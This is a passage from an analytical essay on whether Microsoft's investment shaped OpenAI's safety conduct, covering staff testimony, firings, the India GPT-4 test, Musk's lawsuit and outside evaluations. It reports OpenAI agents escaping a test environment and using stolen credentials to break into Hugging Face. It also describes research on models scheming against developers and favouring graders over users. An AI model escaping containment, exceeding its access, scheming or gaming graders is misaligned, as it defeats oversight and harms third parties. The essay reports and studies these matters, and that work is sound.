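With this answer she rejected the main argument for taking Microsoft's money, which was that OpenAI had to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turned out. Her answer makes sense only if a smaller OpenAI could have served humanity while another company built AGI first.

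Field and Lopatto (2026) covered the trial live for The Verge, and Lopatto wondered why Campbell was there. Campbell had not been a director or an executive, and she had not witnessed any decisions about Musk's donations. Lopatto's doubt was reasonable for the lawsuit, which depended on what OpenAI had promised Musk. But an ordinary employee can be a good witness to mission drift, because she sees which teams grow and which close.

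Campbell's testimony is better evidence that safety work became a lower priority at OpenAI than that Microsoft was the reason. The shift to products she described followed Microsoft's investment, but it also coincided with the success of ChatGPT, which hundreds of new employees had to maintain and sell. She also had a personal grievance because OpenAI had closed her team, though no one disputes the closure.

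### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's staff had a new reason to argue about safety in July 2026, when the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who were all on its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

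OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. Korbak said he was told verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

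Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to the letter, the executive had given Wang access to the account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes, the letter says. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with people outside the company. They deny leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

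The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. The researchers don't deny that Wang opened the email or that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders, but they say this wasn't misconduct under the rules at the time, which they say OpenAI was still working out during the investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules it thinks they broke. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished the three for carelessness, for being too open about safety, or for something the letter leaves out.

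The letter is about safety culture and does not mention Microsoft, investors or funding. In it, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep outside auditors inside the company, to avoid building models that people cannot monitor, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organizations. Balesni came closer to the subject of funding on social media. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a company. That phrase could refer to anything from bad publicity to a planned stock-market listing. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

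David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also objected to how labs handle danger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A nuclear plant can make money for its owners and still shut down when an inspector finds a fault, so his proposal would not require a lab to give up its investors.

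### Resignations over the race between labs

Other people who left in autumn 2026 blamed commercial pressure from competition between labs, not from any particular funder. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in September that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

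He says Anthropic races because it believes that no rival will be as careful and that it therefore has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google. A lab can reach this conclusion without pressure from shareholders, though it needs their money to act on it.

In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic publicly supported some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible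 competitors.

Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, Joe Benton argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He would like the labs to slow down together, but says an agreement to restrain themselves could break antitrust law. If he is right, a better contract with Amazon or Microsoft would do little for safety, because the pressure would still come from rival labs. METR assesses the risks of AI systems, so Benton has an interest in the independent checks he recommends, though he also chose to work there because he already believed in them.

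In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people at the frontier labs who put safety first to leave. He was never an employee of these labs, but he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) wrote that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and competition, but rejected these as reasons to continue.

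Bengio made a more direct argument about money than most people who had resigned, because he offered an alternative. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design and, as he put it, answers to no shareholders. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is more than all the donations OpenAI received by 2021, so public money for safe AI exists, at least in 2026. But Anthropic lost more than six times as much in nine months, and LawZero could not keep up with the frontier labs on $200 million. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

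He was also recruiting, telling readers that LawZero lacked time "and people like you". That doesn't make his advice wrong, but there is a serious case for staying, and he concedes part of it. People inside a lab have information and resources that outsiders do not. They can also put pressure on the lab by threatening to quit, which they can't do once they have left. The danger in staying is that cautious employees keep waiting for the right moment to use their influence while they go on building the technology.

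### How far to trust staff testimony

Current lab employees risk their jobs, and often a lot of equity, when they criticize their employer. By autumn 2026 that equity was worth more than ever, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI was hoping for more than $1 trillion. Public criticism from current staff is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than their public support for a lab's funding. Hubinger and Marks criticized an industry that pays them, although Anthropic's reputation for honesty about risk probably made this safer than it would be elsewhere.

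Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people working at frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Signing with so many others is safer than posting alone. The signatories also asked for the whole field to be able to slow down, which would not put their own employers at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements make staff opinion before 2024 especially hard to judge. Someone who left in 2022 with $2 million in equity could have lost all of it by publicly criticizing the Microsoft deal. The agreements became public in May 2024, and the twelve filed their brief eleven months later. Staff may have been unhappy with the deal before they criticized it publicly, so their earlier silence doesn't show that they approved.

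Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they are a skewed sample because contented staff tend to stay. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, so they were more likely than the average engineer to care about the charter. They also signed a single brief filed by one lawyer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate accounts would be. The 747 signatories of the 2023 letter are no better as a sample of opinion, because many had shares to sell and all were acting in a crisis.

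Working for a competitor hurts the credibility of some claims more than others. Anthropic benefits when its employees call Altman dishonest, as Markov did. It benefits much less when they argue that investors corrupt labs, because Anthropic depends on investors too. Markov is therefore more credible when he makes the argument about shareholders in the twelve's brief than when he judges Altman's character.

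Staff are most reliable about things they experienced directly, such as what a recruiter promised them or when their team closed, especially when a document supports their account. For example, OpenAI's internal memo confirms that the merger veto Amodei complained about existed. Staff know much less about what their lab would have done with different funding. Coxon can compare two labs from the inside, and he found that one took the danger less seriously but that both were racing. Both had taken billions from large technology companies, so even he could not say how a lab without such a funder would have behaved.

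## Did Microsoft's money change how OpenAI behaved?

Microsoft's money changed OpenAI's behavior in at least two ways. In 2022 the prospect of another investment led OpenAI to concentrate on revenue, and in November 2023 Microsoft helped choose the people who would oversee the nonprofit's mission. It is harder to show that the money weakened OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI fell short on safety in those years, but those failures could also have come from the sudden success of ChatGPT, competition with Google and Anthropic, or the leadership of a chief executive whom several senior colleagues did not trust.

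GeekWire reported that many of the details come from exhibits Musk's side selected, and that Microsoft declined to comment on them. The public record is therefore more likely to include evidence that Microsoft pressured OpenAI than evidence that it held back.

### Pressure to earn money

Mira Murati was OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships in 2022 and later its chief technology officer. In notes from that time, she wrote that people at OpenAI mentioned a $100 million revenue target more than any other goal. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. Murati testified that he had also told her directly that Microsoft's further investments depended on it. OpenAI then hired more sales and marketing staff and built up its business with corporate customers.

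This is the best-documented effect of the funding, because a senior executive wrote it down at the time and later testified about it. But Murati heard about the condition from Altman, who may have made it sound stricter than it was. OpenAI also seems to have missed the target by a wide margin. Fortune (2023), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's 2022 revenue was only about $35 million, and Microsoft invested the $10 billion anyway. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which probably reassured Microsoft more than sales would have.

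The sales target still shaped what people worked on. In 2019 OpenAI had avoided building a product because it did not want to change its focus, but three years later the target was its most-discussed goal. But nothing in Murati's account suggests that OpenAI skipped a safety test to meet it.

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and in mid-January Nadella also texted Altman to ask about a paid subscription. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella replied that "getting this in place sooner is best". Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. It had none yet, because legal issues had held up the launch. The subscription went on sale on February 1 for $20 a month, about a week after Microsoft's investment.

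The messages show only mild pressure from Microsoft to make money from ChatGPT, though GeekWire describes this as Microsoft pushing OpenAI. OpenAI already planned to charge, and Altman's reason for hurrying was that it had run out of computing power. ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI would probably have started charging in early 2023 regardless of who its investors were.

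Altman asked Nadella for his preference but had not told the nonprofit's board that ChatGPT was coming out. Two directors, Toner and McCauley, learned of the release from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. That may explain why he didn't think to notify the board, but OpenAI's largest investor still had more say over ChatGPT than two of the directors responsible for the mission.

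### The test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before anyone built it into another product. Microsoft later described this as a safety process the companies had adopted "well ahead of regulation".

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The New Yorker investigation, in a passage quoted by Zvi, identifies the director as McCauley and says the employee asked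 her whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports, citing the investigation, that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12*, an earlier post based on the Journal's report, that Altman allowed it. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's staff objected and Altman did not pursue the matter.

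OpenAI was sometimes the more cautious partner. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* describes another Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft an early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing. Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 anyway, and the chatbot told a reviewer that it wanted to be human. Asked about its trials in India that year, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 and had learned from the results. But those tests used older models, so this doesn't answer the complaint about GPT-4.

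The episode resembles what OpenAI's safety staff had feared in 2019, when they learned how much access Altman had promised Microsoft. Microsoft could test GPT-4 on its own users because its investment had given it a license. OpenAI was also in a weak position to object in 2022, because it ran on Microsoft's computers and was negotiating the $10 billion investment for part of that year. Altman may have kept quiet to protect the deal, but no published document confirms this.

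According to Mowshowitz, Altman also misled people about safety reviews when Microsoft was not involved. Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He later told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review, but OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying this. The license explains how Microsoft was able to skip a review, but OpenAI seems to have taken the reviews lightly for its own reasons.

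### The 20 percent promise and the closed teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, and pledged to give it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that it got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised share.

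These percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the staff estimate of 1 to 2 percent may refer to a larger, later total. If OpenAI's compute had doubled in the meantime, the team would have received 2 to 4 percent of the original total, which is still at least 80 percent less than promised. One researcher added that most of the team's share was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

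The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, though OpenAI disputes that it did so. Murati does not seem to have disputed the shortfall itself. When Leike complained to her, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

None of these accounts describes Microsoft telling OpenAI how to divide its chips. The more likely connection is indirect. OpenAI had been short of computing power for ChatGPT since January, and chips used for safety research could not serve paying customers. But Leike also said the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If OpenAI made the promise mainly to keep its researchers from leaving, it might have broken that promise with any investor.

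Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved their team's work to other parts of the company. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team later that year. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI still had a long-standing group working on harms such as bias and misinformation, and a newer preparedness team that a representative said had top executives' full support. OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee. Many of its members already sat on OpenAI's board, according to VentureBeat, and directors can question what researchers tell them but can't do the research themselves. VentureBeat also noted that OpenAI announced the committee together with the news that it was training its next frontier model.

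These closures are weak evidence that money changed OpenAI's behavior. Superalignment had just lost both its leaders, and one of them, Sutskever, had been absent since the failed attempt to remove Altman. Changes to OpenAI's safety rules are just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI rewrote its framework for catastrophic risks in April 2025, some experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to AI that might copy itself or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned models (versions adapted for a particular use). Dropping those tests would make customized models cheaper to sell, but that doesn't prove OpenAI dropped them to save money.

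### Microsoft's part in November 2023

Microsoft had almost no warning when OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Within hours, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and could file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk."

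Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. That was almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

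Nadella testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that it would have been worse if OpenAI's people had gone to competitors. He had good reason to worry, because Microsoft was building its own products on OpenAI's models. GeekWire reported that he later called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door".

By Tuesday Altman was discussing a new board as part of his return, and he checked names with Microsoft by text. He asked Nadella if one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella wrote, "No." Scott gave one person a "strong no" and then a "Strong strong no". Smith, whom Nadella had added to the conversation, called one candidate "Solid, thoughtful, calm".

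Altman eventually proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who was already on the board. Smith objected that Altman's future "would be decided by Larry", whom he called "smart but so mercurial". He thought this was "too risky". Altman said he would accept it and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced the new board that night.

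At the trial, Musk's lawyers said that the departing directors had known about AI safety and governance, while Nadella's candidates would serve Microsoft's financial interests. Nadella replied, "I proposed mostly general business leaders," and added, "I didn't think the challenge was safety," California Insider reported. He said he wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". His concern was sensible, since almost the whole staff had threatened to leave that week. But the board existed to protect the mission, and Smith objected to Summers because of the danger to Altman.

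### Control without a seat

GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". The messages partly support this. In the public copy, the names of people who did not join the board are blacked out, as are all of Nadella's and Scott's suggestions, so apparently none of their candidates got a seat. The people they rejected didn't get one either, but Summers did, despite Smith's doubts. Microsoft seems to have had more influence over who stayed off the board than over who joined it, but even that is uncertain because the remaining directors might have turned down the same people.

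Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. This was legally correct, but the directors had little choice by then, since most of the staff could move to Microsoft if they refused. Microsoft's influence came from having the computers, the license and the cash to rebuild much of OpenAI elsewhere. Its contractual veto over mergers and changes of structure played no obvious part.

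Still, Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It learned of Altman's firing too late to stop it and could not have reversed the decision alone. If OpenAI's employees had accepted the board's decision, Microsoft's new subsidiary would have had few employees. Microsoft was powerful because Altman and the staff wanted the same outcome. A lab whose employees sided with its board could probably have resisted the same investor.

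But Microsoft got to judge candidates for a board that was supposed to be independent of investors. This is the strongest evidence that Microsoft's money affected how OpenAI governed the mission. Microsoft's formal role as a non-voting observer began weeks later and mattered less. Fortune reported that when Microsoft gave up that role, OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly "to share progress on our mission".

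Taylor and Summers also oversaw an investigation of the events behind Altman's firing. According to Zvi's summary of The New Yorker's account, they limited it to narrow questions about possible crimes, and OpenAI never released a report. Microsoft had wanted Altman back, but nothing in that account suggests it asked for a narrow investigation.

### Safety work that the money paid for

Investors' money also let OpenAI do safety research that the nonprofit could not have afforded. Even $50 million of computing for the Superalignment team would be more than six times what OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2017. The team's old chips were probably worth less than $50 million, but the difference from 2017 is large.

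OpenAI has also let outsiders study models that only a rich lab could train. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint projects. One tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming against their developers. Another found that as training with rewards continues, models can increasingly favor whatever the grader seems to want over the user's instructions. OpenAI would have had little reason to help establish this finding if it cared only about sales.

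OpenAI argues that releasing products is part of its safety method. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that theory and laboratory experiments are not enough and that "we must test systems in the real world". If so, a revenue target that leads to more products could serve the mission. The argument is convenient for a company with products to sell, although it may still be correct. It doesn't excuse the test in India, because the companies had agreed to review models before releasing them, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board about the test.

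In November 2026 OpenAI let outside assessors into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well the company's own tests catch deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

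In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

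The rules on publication are better than those on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees said, Apollo can publicly disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the program as a real step with credible partners, but says it does not meet Altman's September pledge. That seems fair, since these assessors will see far more than an ordinary outside tester but OpenAI still decides whom they can talk to.

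On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that building smarter AI must continue but that people must keep control over their own future. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

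The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. It also places little burden on OpenAI unless its competitors agree. The merge-and-assist clause, by contrast, bound OpenAI even if no other lab made the same promise.

OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence that it will give up money for safety. It says it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI is the only source for that cost, but a company hoping for a stock-market listing had obvious reasons to keep going. But by then Microsoft had given up its exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models, so the pause is weak evidence of how much freedom OpenAI had in 2022 or 2023.

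### Altman, ChatGPT and the race

Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to The New Yorker. Sutskever concluded separately that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior, The Mendocino Voice reported. At the trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

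Mowshowitz thinks the board fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, and that Altman's allies invented the story of a revolt by safety advocates. He thinks the worst charge is that Altman tried to push Toner off the board by falsely telling Sutskever that McCauley wanted her to leave. Altman also hadn't told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which he said was a temporary arrangement for tax reasons. Neither matter had anything to do with Microsoft.

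Altman's character would explain why the board heard so little about India and ChatGPT, and perhaps why OpenAI promised the Superalignment team so much. He also sought huge sums without any push from Microsoft. In February 2024, many employees learned from The Wall Street Journal that he wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip-making venture. He told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike urged him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the effort.

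But Altman can't be the whole explanation, because people at Anthropic describe a similar race under a different chief executive. Toner and McCauley, who voted to fire him, also saw a wider problem. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman's leadership after November 2023 was also tied to Microsoft's money, because the company helped him return. If he was the main cause of OpenAI's later failures on safety, Microsoft is partly responsible.

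ChatGPT's success is the best explanation for the shortage of chips and the shift toward products that Campbell described. It reached 100 million users within two months. At $20 a month, about 420,000 subscribers would bring in $100 million a year, the amount OpenAI had struggled to earn in 2022. Almost any company would have moved people and computers to a product like that. But ChatGPT came out too late to explain the revenue target, and probably too late to explain the test in India. It also ran on computers that Microsoft had supplied.

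Competition from Google and Anthropic likewise explains more about OpenAI's behavior in 2023 and later than in 2022, when neither had a comparable chatbot on the market. OpenAI now says that competition makes caution harder, and it wants shared rules so that careful labs do not fall behind. Competition can also improve safety. For example, Altman promised to admit outside assessors after Anthropic made the same pledge.

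### Evidence that would separate the causes

OpenAI's monthly records of which teams received its chips from 2022 to 2024 would help most, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

- If Microsoft's money was the main cause, safety teams would have lost chips in the months before an investment or a revenue deadline and regained some afterward.
- If ChatGPT was the main cause, their share would have fallen as the number of users rose, whatever Microsoft was negotiating at the time.
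- If competition was the main cause, OpenAI would have moved chips away from safety soon after Google or Anthropic released a strong model.
- If Altman was the main cause, safety teams would have received less than he promised even when OpenAI had chips to spare, and other teams would have similar stories of broken promises.

The draft terms of the 2023 investment would show whether Microsoft ever made the $100 million a written condition. The Deployment Safety Board's files should show who approved the test in India, who objected, and when Altman found out. If he knew while he was negotiating the $10 billion, it would be easier to believe that he kept quiet because of the money.

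Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April 2026. If Microsoft was holding safety back, OpenAI should have become more careful since then, and in some respects it has. But any of three other developments could have made it more careful even under the old contract. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators that September, and OpenAI says it admitted its own assessors to meet commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord.

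## What have courts and regulators decided?

No court or regulator has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission by taking Microsoft's money. Musk's lawsuit came closest, but in May 2026 a jury and then a judge found that he had sued too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the 2025 recapitalization go ahead on conditions meant to put the mission first on safety questions. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain examined the partnership's effect on markets, not on OpenAI's mission.

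### When a deal breaks a charitable trust

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The directors of a cancer charity can't spend its money on a restaurant or sell its laboratory to their friends for half its value. They can sell the laboratory at a fair price if the sale helps the charity fight cancer. A nonprofit may therefore do business with investors, and the legal question is whether a particular deal diverts assets from its purpose.

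Musk relied on a stricter rule. A donor who gives property for a specific charitable purpose can create a charitable trust, which legally requires the recipient to use the gift for that purpose. In her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is meant to support medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general use.

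OpenAI argued that Musk had given money for its general use. Musk said he had given it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning published for anyone to use. If he was right, OpenAI could have breached the trust by moving its technology into a company with investors, even if it needed their money and served humanity well with it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the judge expected the whole case to depend on whether Musk's donations had created a trust. In March 2025 she called that question "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, according to Law360. She offered an early trial instead because of the public interest.

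OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. California once let only the state attorney general enforce a charitable trust, but since 1964 its courts have also heard suits by people with a special interest in one. The judge cited a case in which a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA was allowed to sue when the university didn't hire anyone qualified. Musk had given through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. The judge ruled that Musk could sue anyway, because otherwise a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

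### The evidence that reached trial

In its January order, the court found that Musk had enough evidence for a trial, not that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Some of the evidence concerned what his co-founders had promised him. In September 2017, Musk told them either to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they were setting up a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

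The notes show that Brockman understood he might be misleading a donor, but not that the donor had created a trust. OpenAI announced its for-profit company only sixteen months later, when its circumstances had changed.

The rest of the evidence concerned the charity's property. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. An OpenAI representative testified that the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". Investors and staff would receive that amount before the nonprofit got a share of what was left. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the first $1 billion it invested, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the last $10 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

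Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of duty. He had to show that Microsoft actually knew about the breach and gave substantial help. The judge cited Scott's 2018 email about what the donors would think and the October 2020 notes in which executives discussed "effectively owning" OpenAI. She also cited a plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, which aimed in part to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". The public didn't learn of such a plan until more than two years later.

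Microsoft had a reasonable defense. OpenAI had stated in each investment contract that it was not breaking an obligation to anyone else, and no one testified that anyone had told Microsoft about duties to Musk. The judge dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent this one to trial.

### The verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. According to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and had sued because he couldn't control the company.

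Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, undo the for-profit structure, and award damages to OpenAI's charity. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*, put the damages at $150 billion, while The Decoder (2026) put them at $134 billion.

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

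Musk filed the case in August 2024, so he was too late if he discovered the alleged wrong, or should have discovered it, before August 2021. There was a lot of evidence that he should have. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. When the company was announced, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, Musk tweeted about Microsoft capturing OpenAI.

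Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he didn't grasp how much until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. Some evidence supported him. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", and neither company disclosed the 2021 investment for almost two years. In January the judge thought jurors could reasonably believe either side about the timing, so the case went to trial. But Musk had publicly called OpenAI captured, which made it hard to argue that he had no reason to investigate. After the verdict, the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

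The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline, The Decoder reported, so they did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also claimed there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and the verdict neither supports that claim nor clears them. The deadline did have a purpose, though, because by 2026 investors had put enormous sums into a company whose structure Musk could have challenged years earlier.

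Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court has not ruled on the case. The judge suggested that he would struggle on appeal because when he should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even a successful appeal would probably just lead to another trial.

The judge had also reserved a second phase of the lawsuit for Musk's antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. That phase does not cover the charitable-trust question.

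### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over OpenAI's recapitalization than Musk did. Delaware's attorney general has authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in the state, and California's because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

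Jennings began her review in October 2024. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After she and her California colleague, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. This was probably their most important achievement, although it came five months before they settled the final conditions.

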